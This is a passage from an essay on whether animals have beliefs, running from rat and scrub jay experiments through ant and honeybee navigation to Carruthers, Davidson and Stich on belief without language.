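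Others have proposed looser requirements. In a chapter of a collection edited by Lurz (2009), the philosopher Eric Saidel counts an animal as having beliefs and desires if it directs its behaviour at a goal and can learn new ways of reaching that goal. Carruthers also thinks the lever-pressing test is too strict. Saidel's criterion captures much of what makes beliefs useful, but we need a way to tell when behaviour has a goal. The pigeon pecks at a signal for food, and what it learns about the signal changes its behaviour, but it doesn't get any better at obtaining food.

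A philosopher could also demand more than Heyes and Dickinson do. Butterfill's *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (2001) distinguishes actions that occur because they are reasonable from actions that occur because the agent *takes* them to be reasonable. Someone who sees the last bus about to leave may run without considering whether she hopes to reach it in time or to make the driver wait. Butterfill thinks rats, dogs and infants act only in this unreflective way. Heyes and Dickinson's criteria require no more than this, since a rat can combine what it knows about a lever with how much it wants sucrose without considering whether it has a good reason to press.

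### Beliefs or associations

Even if a rat passes both tests, we could still try to explain its behaviour by associations between the lever, the action and the food. If the rat has come to associate pressing with the food, it thinks of the food when it is about to press, and its disgust at the food holds it back. On this explanation, pressing reminds the rat of food, as a song can remind someone of a summer, but the rat doesn't believe that pressing *causes* food.

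But simple links between pairs of things don't explain everything rats do. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned that the correct response depended on which signal was present. Overall, the signals and the responses all had equally strong links with food. After devaluation, the rats made a response less often only when it was the correct one for the signal. A link from the signal to the food, or from the response to the food, should have affected correct and incorrect responses alike. The study therefore favours Rescorla's idea that the signal is linked to a whole relation, *this response produces this food*.

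An associative structure of this kind is hard to distinguish from a belief. It represents a relation between an action and an outcome, applies in the right circumstances, and affects behaviour differently when the value of the outcome changes. Critics who prefer to call it an association are partly disagreeing with Heyes and Dickinson about terminology. But the disagreement is also substantive if they deny that the rat represents the action as causing the outcome, rather than just occurring with it.

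Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues tried to test whether rats have causal beliefs in 2006. Rats learned that a light came before a tone, and that the same light came before food. If the tone then sounded by itself, the rats looked for food, as if they had inferred that the light must have been on. But if a rat had just produced the tone by pressing a lever, it looked for food less. That makes sense if the rat understood that its own action, not the light, had caused the tone. Dominic Dwyer and colleagues proposed instead in 2009 that pressing the lever got in the way of looking for food. The case for causal beliefs in rats therefore rests mainly on the older contingency experiments. These show that rats are sensitive to whether an action affects the outcome, but not exactly how they represent it.

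### Scrub jays and food that goes bad

Dickinson later worked with Nicola Clayton on western scrub jays, which hide food and come back for it. In 1998 they let jays hide wax worms and peanuts in trays of sand. The jays preferred worms, but some had learned that worms rot if they stay hidden for several days. These jays searched mainly where they had hidden worms when they returned after 4 hours, but mainly where they had hidden peanuts after 124 hours. Jays that had never found rotten worms looked for worms after both delays. The experimenters had taken the food away before the test, so the birds couldn't find it by smell.

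Other experiments changed the jays' desires and beliefs more directly. Jays that had just eaten a lot of one food searched mostly where they had hidden a different one. This was in effect a devaluation test that relied on memory. In 2003 Clayton, Dickinson and Kara Yu let jays hide crickets and then, before the jays could recover them, showed them that crickets now rotted at a different rate than they had learned. The jays changed where they searched accordingly. They had never found anything bad in those hiding places, so they must have combined an old memory of what they had hidden with newer information about how long it lasts.

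Clayton, Dickinson and Nathan Emery have argued from such results that the jays recover food rationally, on the basis of beliefs and desires. The jays' memories look belief-like, because how a jay uses them depends on what it wants and what else it has learned. Jays also use these memories for more than finding food. Emery and Clayton reported in 2001 that jays that had stolen other birds' food later moved their own to new places when alone, if another jay had watched them hide it.

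The jays have not fully passed Heyes and Dickinson's test, since nobody has shown that a jay digs at a spot because it believes that digging produces food. It may approach places linked with good food as automatically as the chicks approached the bowl. Recovering food is also the sort of natural behaviour that evolution can make look rational. Insects rot faster in hot weather, so jays might have evolved a special mechanism that makes every hidden insect less appealing when one turns out to be bad. But Selvino de Kort, Dickinson and Clayton reported in 2005 that jays can also learn the opposite rule, in which a food is bad soon after they hide it and good later. It is harder to see why evolution would have prepared them for that.

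## Honeybees and desert ants finding their way

A scrub jay can know where it hid a worm without knowing that digging will produce it. Carruthers argued in 2004 that knowing where things are can be enough for an animal to have beliefs and desires, and that even honeybees have this kind of knowledge. His argument depends on how insects navigate, which is easiest to explain with desert ants.

### How an ant keeps track of home

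*Cataglyphis fortis* lives on salt pans in Tunisia, where workers search alone for insects that have died in the heat. An ant may be more than a hundred metres from her nest with hardly any landmarks in sight, yet once she finds food she runs almost straight home. She does this by path integration, keeping a running total of the directions and distances she has travelled. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) reports that she gets direction from light in the sky, the earth's magnetic field and the wind. She gets distance from a kind of step counter and from how fast the ground moves past her eyes.

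We can write the running total as two numbers, her distance east and her distance north of the nest. Each time she walks a distance *d* at an angle *θ* clockwise from north, they change like this:

- east = east + *d* sin *θ*
- north = north + *d* cos *θ*

Her home vector, the straight line back to the nest, is the same two numbers with their signs reversed.

Suppose a desert ant walks 30 metres east from her nest and then 40 metres north. Her home vector is now √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres long and points roughly south-west. If someone then carries her 20 metres further east, her home vector stays the same, because she didn't walk those 20 metres. She follows it to a spot 20 metres east of the nest and starts searching there.

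Nothing at the place where she was released could have directed her to that spot. We can explain why she went there only by a quantity that she stored earlier and still carries, so she is doing more than sensing. The quantity can also be wrong, because its function is to give the direction and distance of the nest, and after the move it gives those of a patch of bare ground.

Markus Knaden and Rüdiger Wehner showed in 2006 how strongly the vector controls the ant. They carried ants from a feeder to their own nest entrance, where they could smell the nest and meet nestmates going in and out. The ants ran away from the entrance, in the direction that would have taken them home from the feeder. An ant's running total resets to zero only once she is inside the nest.

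An ant normally pinpoints her nest entrance by following the plume of carbon dioxide that drifts out of it. In *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants*, Spehr, Eschenhagen and Knaden (2026) released ants in this plume, half a metre from their own nest. Over 90 per cent of the ants that still had 10 metres of home vector left ignored the plume, while 97 per cent of those that had already run off the whole vector followed it. Ignoring plumes on the way home is usually sensible, since other colonies' nests also give off carbon dioxide and their residents attack intruders. But even after two hours in the sun, which killed fourteen ants, 76 per cent of the survivors still ignored the plume and ran past their own nest.

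The same experimenters found that this behaviour depends on what the ant is doing, though it looks as rigid as anything in the stories about digger wasps. An ant that reaches the end of her vector without finding the nest searches in widening loops and keeps track of her distance from where the search began. The experimenters put searching ants in the plume when they were 10 metres from that point. These ants also had a 10-metre vector, but 70 per cent followed the plume. The experimenters tested only this distance, and they don't know whether the ant keeps two separate vectors or uses one vector differently when searching.

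### What a waggle dance conveys

Honeybees also integrate their paths, and a forager can communicate the result to other bees. When she returns from a good source of food, she may dance on the vertical comb inside the dark hive. She moves in a figure of eight, waggling her body through the middle. The angle between this waggling run and straight up matches the angle between the food and the direction of the sun. The longer she waggles, the farther away the food is. For example, at midday in the northern hemisphere, a run 30 degrees to the right of vertical indicates food 30 degrees west of south. Even if the forager had to fly around a mountain, her dance indicates the straight line to the food, as *Large Scale Homing in Honeybees* explains.

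Other bees learn what kind of food there is by sampling what the dancer has brought back, not from the dance. They can't see her dance in the dark, and Hadjitofi, Messerich and colleagues (2025), in *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour*, propose that a follower senses how the dancer pushes its antennae and combines this with its own position relative to gravity.

They also tested how good the resulting vector is. They trained foragers to visit a feeder in a tunnel with a black-and-white pattern on its walls and floor. Bees judge distance by how much the scene moves past them, so they register a few metres of this tunnel as several hundred, and their dances signal the longer distance. The distance they store is therefore another quantity that can be wrong. They then caught bees leaving the hive and made them fly through a different tunnel, 2 metres long, which often pointed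 up to 45 degrees away from the food. Some of these bees had visited the feeder before, and others had only followed a dance.

When they came out, both groups turned towards where the food should have been. Their average heading was accurate, but individual bees varied widely, and some of the recruits were more than 90 degrees off. A follower therefore seems to get a rough location from the dance and probably needs smells and landmarks to find the flowers. The experiment doesn't quite show that the bees allowed for the detour. After a 45-degree detour, a bee aiming at the food's location should have turned 52 degrees, and one resuming her original direction 45, but the bees' headings varied too much to distinguish the two.

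### Carruthers's argument from one record and several goals

Carruthers argues that a bee uses the same information about direction and distance for different purposes. Suppose a bee has learned that there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive. He describes what she does with this information as two practical inferences:

| Belief about the nectar | Belief about her own position | Desire | Movement |
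|---|---|---|---|
| It is 200 metres north of the hive. | She is at the hive. | Nectar | She flies 200 metres north. |
| It is 200 metres north of the hive. | She is at the nectar. | The hive | She flies 200 metres south. |

The bee has the same belief about the nectar in both rows, but she does the opposite thing because her goal and location are different. She also uses the distance when deciding whether to dance. Bees are less likely to dance for the more distant of two equally good sources, for dilute nectar, and in the evening or before a storm, when recruits might not get back. Carruthers concludes that bees have separate information states and goal states, which combine according to their contents. He guesses that a bee can have a few dozen kinds of desire and a few thousand kinds of belief.

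Carruthers considers the objection that the bee's record might not include anything about nectar, and that the taste of nectar might just make a follower fly wherever the dance indicates. He replies that followers ignore dances even for rich food if it is too far away, so the bee must combine what is there with how far away it is before deciding. This shows that the two kinds of information interact, but it isn't clear that they interact as a belief and a desire do. The cricket also weighs several quantities when it sings or keeps quiet, and Carruthers denies that this requires beliefs.

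There is better evidence of a shared record in ants. Voegeli and colleagues describe experiments in which ants walked to a feeder and were then carried somewhere else to find their own way home. After many such trips, the ants had somewhat changed the direction of their home vector, and the direction in which they set out for the food had shifted by the same angle. This makes sense if a single record guides both trips, since changing it for one goal changes how the ant pursues the other. The result also shows that the record is limited, because an ant that could store separate facts about the way out and the way back would have solved the problem, and these ants never did, even after dozens of trips.

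Carruthers's main rival explanation is that the bee has a separate mechanism for each behaviour, running directly from the senses to movement, as in some robots designed by the engineer Rodney Brooks. Carruthers counts at least five behaviours that would need one:

- scouting from the hive;
- returning to the hive;
- deciding whether to dance, and dancing;
- returning to a known source of food;
- following a dance and flying to the place it indicates.

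Each mechanism would have to repeat much the same calculation of direction and distance. Carruthers finds this hard to believe because the calculations are demanding and a bee's brain is small.

This is a good argument against five completely separate mechanisms. But a designer could avoid the repetition by building a single navigation system that supplies vectors to five routines, each with its own trigger. A full stomach, for instance, might trigger the routine for going home. A bee built this way would have something like beliefs, because her record would have several uses, but it is less clear that she would have desires. Carruthers's account requires that any of a bee's goals can in principle combine with any of her information to produce behaviour she has never shown before. With five routines, she could fly to new places, but only for the same few reasons. Bees use the same sort of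 record for nectar, pollen, water, tree sap and possible nest sites, which supports Carruthers's view. The support would be stronger if a bee used a stored location for a purpose her ancestors never had.

### Knowing where a thing is

Anyone making this argument also needs to answer Dickinson and Heyes, who required that the animal believe its action causes the outcome. No one has shown that a bee believes her flying gets her nectar.

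Carruthers replies that a creature can reason from spatial information alone about how to get what it wants. Someone who wants a beer and remembers that there is one in the fridge just starts walking to the kitchen, without first thinking that walking will cause her to have the beer. In the same way, a bee with information about the nectar's location only needs to fly there, and the causal connection between flying and getting the nectar can remain implicit in how its flying works.

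He also thinks Dickinson overlooked a possibility in assuming that an action without a causal belief behind it must come from an inborn program or from conditioning. Path integration doesn't fit either description very well. A forager that finds a new patch of flowers can fly home along a line she has never flown before, and so has never been rewarded for flying. Her ability to add up distances is presumably inborn, but she learns the total on that trip.

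The beer example is not entirely convincing, because the person knows that walking will get her to the fridge and would stop if she found that it didn't. Dickinson could say that this knowledge makes her walk rational, even though she doesn't think about it. He could also cite the chicks that kept chasing a retreating food bowl, since they acted on where the food was without knowing what their movements achieved.

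But unlike the chicks, which could see the bowl, the bee is flying towards something out of sight, and whether she flies there depends on whether she is setting out or going home. Carruthers seems right that causal beliefs are only one kind of belief that can guide action. Heyes and Dickinson can still ask for a devaluation test, to see whether a bee stops flying to a food that she has come to dislike.

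### Detecting, tracking and decoupling

In a 2003 book on the evolution of human thought, the Australian philosopher Kim Sterelny distinguished several ways animals use information. These distinctions help show how close bees come to having beliefs.

The simplest way to act on information is through a detection system, which links one cue to one kind of response. Many ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest, identifying them by the oleic acid that forms as a body decays. If someone dabs oleic acid on a healthy ant, her nestmates carry her out too, even while she struggles.

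An animal that uses several cues to track the same thing is harder to fool. Sterelny calls this use of several cues robust tracking. The term describes how an animal gets information, and the animal may still do only one thing with it. For example, a bird that recognises hawks by their shape, their calls and other birds' alarms could respond to all of these by diving into a bush.

A decoupled representation is stored information that is not tied to any one response and that the animal can use for several purposes, much like a belief.

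Bees are capable of robust tracking, since they find their way using the sun, polarised light, landmarks and the movement of the scene below them. Their records of where food is are also partly decoupled, because the same record guides the flight out, the flight back and the dance. An ant's home vector affects whether she follows a plume, and Bollig, Freire and colleagues (2026) note in *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants* that ants fight strangers most fiercely when the vector indicates that they are close to home.

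But decoupling comes in degrees, and the insects' uses for these records are few and closely related. A person who knows where a shop is, by contrast, can go there to buy bread or meet a friend, direct a stranger to it, or avoid it because she owes the owner money. Also, an effect of a stored quantity is not necessarily a use of what it represents. If a long home vector simply weakens the ant's response to carbon dioxide, this could be a fixed connection between two systems, and the ant need not be concluding anything about whose nest it is.

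### The Generality Constraint

Carruthers requires beliefs to have structure. The British philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a demanding test of this, the Generality Constraint. Under it, someone who can think that the cat is hungry and that the dog is asleep must also be able to think that the cat is asleep and that the dog is hungry. Otherwise we would have no reason to say her thoughts are made of parts she can recombine.

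A scout bee looking for a new nest site can register that one tree cavity is 200 metres north of the hive and another is 300 metres east of it. Carruthers doubts that any bee ever represents how two such cavities lie relative to each other, so bees seem to fail the test.

Carruthers answered in 2004 that bees might be able to have such beliefs even if they never do. Hardly anyone has ever thought that mountains are harder to eat than rocks, but we could all think it if we had a reason to. If bees have mental maps, the relation between the cavities is implicit in the map, but they have no interest in it. If they only have vectors that start or end at the hive, they can't work out the relation. In that case, Carruthers attributes the limitation to how bees form beliefs and their poor ability to draw inferences, not to a lack of structure in the beliefs themselves.

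In *Invertebrate Minds*, Carruthers instead proposes a weaker test, in which each part of a thought must be able to combine with some other parts but need not combine with every concept the creature has. He thinks people can combine almost any concepts because we can suppose things at will, as a child does when she pretends that a banana is a telephone. He would find it odd if having a mind required the ability to pretend.

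The weaker test seems more reasonable, and bees have a good chance of passing it. The distances and directions they learn vary independently, and the destination can be nectar, pollen, water or a cavity. But passing the test only shows that bees behave as if their information had reusable parts. Carruthers also requires those parts to exist inside the bee and affect what she does.

Calvo Garzón (2008) argues this point in *On the Cognitive Architecture of Insects and Other Information-Processing Systems*, using an artificial neural network that Jeffrey Elman built in 1998. Elman trained it to predict the next word in simple sentences. During training, "boy" appeared only as the subject of a sentence. The network still predicted "boy" as a possible next word after "the girl talks to", because it had learned that "boy" otherwise behaves much like "girl" and "man". All its knowledge was spread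 over a single set of connections, with no separate item for each fact. A bee's brain might work this way too. If so, her beliefs would not be distinct in the way Carruthers requires, however flexibly she behaved.

Calvo Garzón also argues that if ants and bees have minds by Carruthers's standard, so do plants, and he counts this against the standard. This objection worries me less than it might, because to meet the standard a plant would have to use one record for several goals, as bees seem to do.

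### Maps or learned vectors

The most disputed question in the field has been whether bees have mental maps, also called cognitive maps. *The Role of Landscapes and Landmarks in Bee Navigation* distinguishes an animal that learns separate places and the routes between them from one that knows how the places lie relative to each other. The second animal can travel directly between two places without having learned a route. Biologists long treated such shortcuts as the best evidence of a mental map.

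James Gould reported in 1986 that honeybees could take shortcuts. He trained bees to visit a feeder, carried them from the hive in a dark box and released them somewhere else. If there was a prominent landmark nearby, they flew directly to the feeder. Otherwise, they flew in the compass direction that would have led from the hive to the feeder. Other researchers had trouble repeating this result.

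Randolf Menzel and colleagues got more detailed results in 2005 with harmonic radar, which can follow a single bee carrying a tiny transponder. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* describes what happened when they caught bees leaving a feeder several hundred metres from the hive and released them elsewhere in the area:

1. The bee flew the direction and distance that would have taken her home from the feeder.
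2. She then flew about as if searching.
3. Finally she flew straight for several hundred metres, either to the hive or to the feeder and then the hive, although she could see neither when she set off.

The flights to the feeder are the most interesting, because a remembered direction home could not alone explain them. *Navigation outside of the box* summarises later experiments in which bees knew one feeding place from experience and another only from a dance. Some flew directly from one to the other, and how often they did depended on the distance and angle between the two.

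A bee might manage this without a map. Suppose she recognises a tree and remembers that the hive is 300 metres west of it and that the feeder is 300 metres north of the hive. Adding the two vectors gives her a direct route from the tree to the feeder, about 424 metres to the north-west.

James Cheeseman, Menzel and colleagues tried to rule out one version of this explanation in 2014. They gave bees a general anaesthetic, which disrupted their internal clocks and therefore their use of the sun as a compass. The bees set off in the wrong direction, but once they discovered the mistake they got home as quickly and accurately as other bees. If they had been relying on vectors tied to the sun, they should have gone wrong again. Allen Cheung and a dozen other researchers were unconvinced, since the bees could have taken their bearings from the landscape instead.

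Voegeli and colleagues have since shown that even a real shortcut doesn't require a map. They trained ants in narrow channels that hid everything except a strip of sky. Two feeders were 4.5 and 5.7 metres from the nest, in directions 45 degrees apart, so they were about 4.1 metres from each other. When an ant arrived at the first feeder and found it gone, the experimenters let her into a new channel that ran past the second feeder's position.

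Of 60 ants, 40 went towards the second feeder before making their first turn, which is a modest majority. Ants that knew only the first feeder split almost evenly, with 8 going left and 9 right. Where the ants searched was more telling. A narrow view of the sky distorts an ant's compass in a predictable way, and the ants concentrated their search nearer to where the distorted compass would have put the second feeder than to its real position.

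The experimenters think the ant recalls the second feeder's position relative to the nest and walks until her running total matches it. She does not need to represent the line between the feeders. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, found that walking bumblebees can also keep several vectors in long-term memory, which they think could be the basis for a map made of vectors. Voegeli and colleagues are reluctant to suggest even this for ants, because they see no sign that ants attach these vectors to any familiar place other than the nest.

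An experiment by Bollig and colleagues suggests that ants can at least connect a way home with something that happened elsewhere. The researchers let two colonies fight over food for a day, 10 metres from one of the nests. They later took ants from that nest to a distant field, let them run off their home vectors, and put some of them with ants from the rival colony. These ants then shifted their search in the direction that would have led home from the battleground, while ants that met no enemies did not. Each group had only ten ants, so the experiment needs repeating.

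The dispute about maps matters less for the question of belief than for the Generality Constraint. An insect that combines a stored vector with its present position to reach a place by a new route is already using information flexibly, even without a map. A map would give the bee information about how any two places on it are related, which is why the dispute bears on the Generality Constraint. Insects can also get home from unfamiliar spots by moving in whichever direction makes the view look more like one they remember. If this explains the bees' final straight flights, they needn't have combined any stored facts, which would be worse for Carruthers's argument than either of the other explanations.

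### Dances that point into a lake

James and Carol Gould described an experiment that seemed to show bees checking a dance against what they already knew. They trained some bees to visit weak sugar water on a boat in the middle of a lake, and others to visit sugar water on the shore, equally far from the hive. When they made both solutions much stronger, both groups danced. Many recruits came to the shore, but none to the boat. When the Goulds moved the boat closer to the far shore, more recruits flew out to it, so the bees were not just unwilling to cross water.

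If bees reject such dances, they must compare the place a dance indicates with their memory of what is there, and find the message implausible. This would be impressive evidence of belief. Carruthers reports that Mandyam Srinivasan and colleagues later got the same result by chance while studying how bees measure distance. Menzel (2023), in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, also argues that bees use their memory of the landscape when they follow dances.

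But Margaret Wray, Thomas Seeley and colleagues tested the claim directly in 2008 and concluded that bees do not reject dances for implausible places. A shortage of recruits at a boat is also ambiguous, because bees may follow the dance and fly out but fail to find a feeder with no landmarks or flowers around it. It is safer not to rely on the lake experiment, and Carruthers's main argument doesn't need it. His argument depends on bees using one record for several purposes, whether or not they doubt what they learn from others.

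### Computation without a mind

Aguilera Dreyse (2013), in *Mindedness*, accepts that bees carry out complicated computations on stored information, but denies that this gives them minds. Carruthers shows that inborn routines and conditioning can't explain what bees do, and concludes that beliefs and desires must. Aguilera Dreyse thinks this is a false choice, because there is a third kind of explanation, in which a system computes with symbols that represent its surroundings but has no mental states.

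His example is the Mars rovers *Opportunity* and *Curiosity*. They receive instructions from Earth, but signals take so long to arrive that the rovers must do much on their own, including navigating and regulating their temperature. Some of their internal states represent their surroundings, and these combine with other states that set what the rover is to do. This looks much like Carruthers's belief-desire architecture, yet few people think the rovers have minds. Even a computation with the form of a practical inference, such as the bee's, might be only a computation.

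The appeal to what people think of rovers isn't very strong by itself. Searle made a similar appeal about thermostats, and someone who accepts Carruthers's standard can say a rover that met it would have a simple mind. Carruthers could also ask whether the rovers have a range of goals that combine freely with what they have registered, or just carry out a list of tasks.

Aguilera Dreyse holds that psychological explanations are about a whole agent, whose beliefs and desires make its actions reasonable. People also have specialised systems that compute without their knowledge, for instance in early vision, but the person can use the results in thinking about all sorts of things. He sees no such thinker in the bee, and he thinks a mind needs information that is generally available and integrated across the whole creature.

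Part of this disagreement is about the word "mind", and under Shettleworth's definition the bee is cognitive either way. But experimenters can also investigate integration by checking whether what an insect learns on one kind of task affects what it does on another. The ants whose home vector influences how they fight show a little integration, but far less than the sort of agent Aguilera Dreyse has in mind would.

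## A dog under the wrong tree: belief without language

Few people would be shocked to hear that bees have no beliefs, but most dog owners would protest if they heard the same about dogs. In the 1970s the American philosopher Norman Malcolm told a story about a dog chasing the neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves just before reaching it, and climbs a maple. The dog misses the swerve, puts his paws on the trunk of the oak, and barks up into its branches. Anyone watching would say that he thinks the cat went up the oak.

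Malcolm believed it would almost certainly be true to say that the dog *thinks* the cat went up the oak. But he denied that the dog can *have the thought* that it did, because that would require the dog to be aware of what he thinks, and Malcolm held that only creatures with language can be.

Donald Davidson used the story to argue that the dog has no beliefs, though he saw no reason to be less kind to creatures without thoughts. In *Rational Animals*, Davidson (1982) accepts that we explain and predict what dogs do by attributing beliefs and desires to them, and that we have no practical alternative. But he denies that this makes the attributions true. Someone who knows nothing about weapons might watch a heat-seeking missile follow an aeroplane and have no better explanation than that the missile wants to destroy the plane and believes it can do so by turning. He would be justified in saying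 this, but he would be wrong, because the desire and the beliefs belonged to the people who built the missile.

Fellows makes a similar point in *Animal Belief* about a dog that rushes up to a bone-shaped piece of plastic. The best explanation of the dog's behavior may be that it believed there was a bone on the lawn, but Fellows thinks that the dog, unlike a person in the same situation, doesn't literally believe this. Dennett would see less of a gap here, because he thinks having beliefs is mostly a matter of behaving in ways that can be reliably predicted by attributing beliefs.

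The missile example gives Davidson's view little support, as he more or less admits. Many animals behave in much more varied ways than missiles do, and we often have no better way to explain their behavior than by attributing beliefs and desires to them. He therefore needs another reason to think we are wrong to attribute a belief to the dog.

### A belief among other beliefs

The oak happens to be older than any other tree nearby. Does the dog think that the cat is in the oldest tree around, or that it is in the tree it climbed last time? A person could believe one of these things without believing the other, and we could ask her which she believed. Davidson finds it hard to make sense of the question for a dog. His argument goes roughly like this:

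1. To believe something is to believe that some particular thing is so. Believing that the cat went up *that oak* is different from believing that it went up *the oldest tree in sight*, even if they are the same tree.
2. A belief's place in a network of other beliefs makes it the belief it is. Someone who thinks that a cat went up a tree must also believe many general things about trees, such as that they grow, need water and can burn. No single one of these is essential, but without a good number of them we would have no reason to say that her belief is about a tree.
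3. The dog has no such network. Only a very complex pattern of behaviour would show that he had one, and Davidson thinks only creatures with language behave in such a complex way.
4. The dog therefore doesn't believe that the cat went up the tree, and the same reasoning applies to any other belief we might attribute to him.

Davidson did not consider this a proof. He said it suggested only that there probably can't be *much* thought without language.

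The question about the oak makes more sense than Davidson allows. Suppose a dog watches someone put a biscuit in a red box on the left and leave a blue box on the right empty. While the dog is out of the room, she swaps the boxes and makes sure he won't be able to smell the biscuit. If he then goes to the left, he was keeping track of the place, and if he goes to the red box, he was keeping track of the box. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* reports that several philosophers, including Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, have replied to Davidson along these lines, arguing that scientists can learn how an animal thinks of things by studying what it can tell apart. Such tests probably won't show that a dog thinks of an oak as the oldest tree in sight, but then the answer to Davidson's question is no.

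The claim about networks is also difficult to assess, because Davidson doesn't say how large the network must be. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that no two people have all the same beliefs about anything, so on a strong version of the claim, no two people could have beliefs about the same thing. A weaker version might require only a fair number of related beliefs. A small child can think that a cat is up a tree without knowing that trees need water. A dog may expect trees to stay where they are, to be solid, and to have branches he can't reach. These expectations don't amount to our concept of a tree, but they are the ones that matter in a chase. So Davidson has good grounds for saying that the dog doesn't think of the oak as we do, but they don't show that the dog doesn't think of it at all.

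### Surprise

Davidson put more weight on another argument, which starts from what happens when a believer turns out to be wrong:

1. A creature that has beliefs must be capable of being surprised.
2. To be surprised is, among other things, to come to believe that one's earlier belief was false.
3. This is a belief about a belief, so a creature that has beliefs must have the concept of belief.
4. To have the concept of belief, it must understand that a belief can be true or false, depending on how things really are.
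5. It can understand this only if it communicates in language.
6. A creature without language therefore has no beliefs.

Davidson's example is someone who believes that she has a coin in her pocket, turns the pocket out, and finds nothing. To be surprised, she must notice the contrast between what she believed before and what she believes now, not merely stop believing the coin is there. A creature without beliefs could be startled, but he thinks it could not be surprised.

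Davidson discusses a case that the philosopher Donald Weiss imagined to show that a creature could reflect without language. Arthur is a "superdog" from another planet who hatches on earth and grows up alone. One day he heats a piece of metal and finds that he still can't hammer it flat. He paces around, then sits still for fifteen minutes. Suddenly he jumps up, builds a much bigger fire, and succeeds. Davidson agrees that if Arthur was surprised, Arthur had beliefs and could reflect on them, but objects that Weiss's description of Arthur's movements assumes what Weiss wanted to prove.

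Davidson explains why language matters by comparing a creature on its own to a person bolted to the ground. She can tell an object's direction, but she can't move to get a second line of sight and work out its distance. In what Davidson calls triangulation, two creatures that share a language can compare their responses to the same object, and so get the idea of how it is apart from how either of them takes it to be.

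Murphy, in *Donald Davidson*, a guide for students, illustrates the point with two monkeys that scream at lions. In poor light, one of them reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle, which gives the other an example of a mistake. A lone monkey could make the same mistake, and suffer for it, without being able to think of it as a mistake.

Davidson admits that he doesn't know how to show that language is the only way to get the idea of objective truth, but he can't think of another. The philosopher Robert Lurz points out that people attribute beliefs to dogs by watching what the dogs do, so an animal might attribute beliefs to other animals in the same way. Whether chimpanzees do this is controversial, but experimenters can investigate it.

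A bigger problem comes earlier, in the claim about surprise. Carruthers explains surprise without any beliefs about beliefs. In his account, something in the person's head detects a conflict between *there is a coin in my pocket* and *there is no coin in my pocket*, then makes her more alert, widens her eyes, and turns her attention to the pocket. Both contents are about a coin and a pocket, not about what she believes. This seems to be all the surprise that belief requires. A belief has to be open to correction when the world turns out differently, but the believer doesn't have to think of herself as correcting it.

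*Animal Belief* (2000), a journal article by Fellows, finds Davidson's argument inadequate but defends its conclusion in another way. Fellows holds that a believer must be able to distinguish a change in its beliefs from a change in the world, and that it needs language to do so. Suppose Malcolm's dog gets a good view into the oak and sees no cat. Either the cat has left or it was never there. If the dog thinks the cat has left, he might search outwards from the oak, but if he thinks it was never there, he might go back to where he last saw it running. A dog that chose the right search for the circumstances would be drawing a distinction much like the one Fellows wants. But both possibilities are about where the cat was, so it isn't clear why the dog would need to think about his own beliefs, let alone talk about them.

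### Stich's dilemma

The American philosopher Stephen Stich thought that neither side could win this argument. In *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (1979), he holds that we expect a belief to play a certain part in producing behaviour, and that we also expect to be able to say what is believed. The two go together in the people around us, so we rarely notice that they are separate.

The case for saying that Stich's dog, Fido, has beliefs rests on a comparison with people. Fido sees his master bury a meaty bone in the yard, then goes out and digs at that spot. What he saw put him in some state that, together with something he wants, makes him dig. Similarly, a man who has seen his wife put beer in the refrigerator goes and takes one when he later gets thirsty from eating salty crisps. Stich thinks it would be remarkable if beliefs and desires explained what the man does but something entirely different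 explained what the dog does.

It is hard to say what Fido believes. He doesn't know what bones do in a body. He would take no interest in the tiny bones of the middle ear or the collarbone of a blue whale. He can't tell a real bone from a plastic one coated with flavoured soya protein, and nobody can explain the difference to him. If a person knew this little about bones and could never learn more, we would not say that he had beliefs about them.

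The Australian philosopher David Armstrong thought we could get around this. When we say that the dog believes a bone is buried there, we identify what its belief is about without claiming to know how the dog thinks of it. Animal psychologists might have to work for generations before anyone could say exactly what the dog believes.

Stich replies by imagining that they succeed in producing a complete list of the shapes, surfaces and smells that make Fido treat something as a bone. We still couldn't say Fido believes that an object with those geometrical and chemical properties is in front of him, since he knows no geometry or chemistry. In Stich's view, we can put someone's belief into our own words only if that person shares a large part of our network of beliefs, and no discovery about dogs will change this.

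This resembles Davidson's argument, but Stich draws a different conclusion from it. Fido may still have a state that does what beliefs do, even though we have no sentence for it. Whether we should call it a belief is awkward either way:

- If we do, we have to accept beliefs that nobody can express. It is then hard to say what would make them true, and therefore whether the dog reasons well, since good reasoning generally leads from truths to further truths.
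- If we don't, we have to say the same about people whose views are different enough from ours, such as scientists in the distant future. Whether a state is a belief would also depend on how much its owner resembles us, which is not a distinction that a science of behaviour could use.

Stich concludes that our ordinary concept of belief doesn't settle whether animals have beliefs, and adapts an answer from his young son: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." He suspects that if psychologists refined the concept, content would be one of the first things they gave up.

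In *Why believe in contentless beliefs?*, Hutto accepts something like this for the most basic beliefs, which he thinks people share with other animals. He holds that these beliefs have no content and don't represent situations. But Malcolm's dog seems to have got something wrong. If nothing in him represents the cat as being in the oak, we need another explanation of what his mistake consists in.

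### Describing a thought from outside

Stich's dilemma loses some of its force if we can identify a belief without putting it into the believer's own terms. Carruthers defends this idea in *On Being Simple Minded*, the 2004 paper in which he argued that bees have beliefs. One of his examples is an ape fishing for termites. It is natural to say she believes that the mound contains termites, but we start to feel awkward about saying so when we consider that she probably doesn't distinguish termites from ants while also classing both as insects, or know that termites reproduce.

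Carruthers thinks this awkwardness has more to do with our sentences than with the ape. When we complete the sentence "she believes that…", we normally express a thought we can have ourselves. But Einstein presumably had thoughts that most of us can't have, and nobody concludes from this that he didn't have them. We can describe such thoughts from outside. We may not know how the ape thinks of termites, but we can say that she believes *of* the termites in the mound that they are there, and that she wants to eat them.

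This is a good reply to anyone who argues that an animal believes nothing if we can't say exactly what it believes. It is less effective against Davidson, who had considered this way of speaking. He pointed out that to believe something *of* that tree, the dog must still have some way of picking it out, and he doubted that we could say what that was. Aguilera Dreyse raises a related objection about bees, arguing that Carruthers doesn't convincingly explain what makes an animal's concept the concept it is. Experiments like the one with the boxes can narrow down the possibilities, but only when those possibilities would lead the animal to behave differently.

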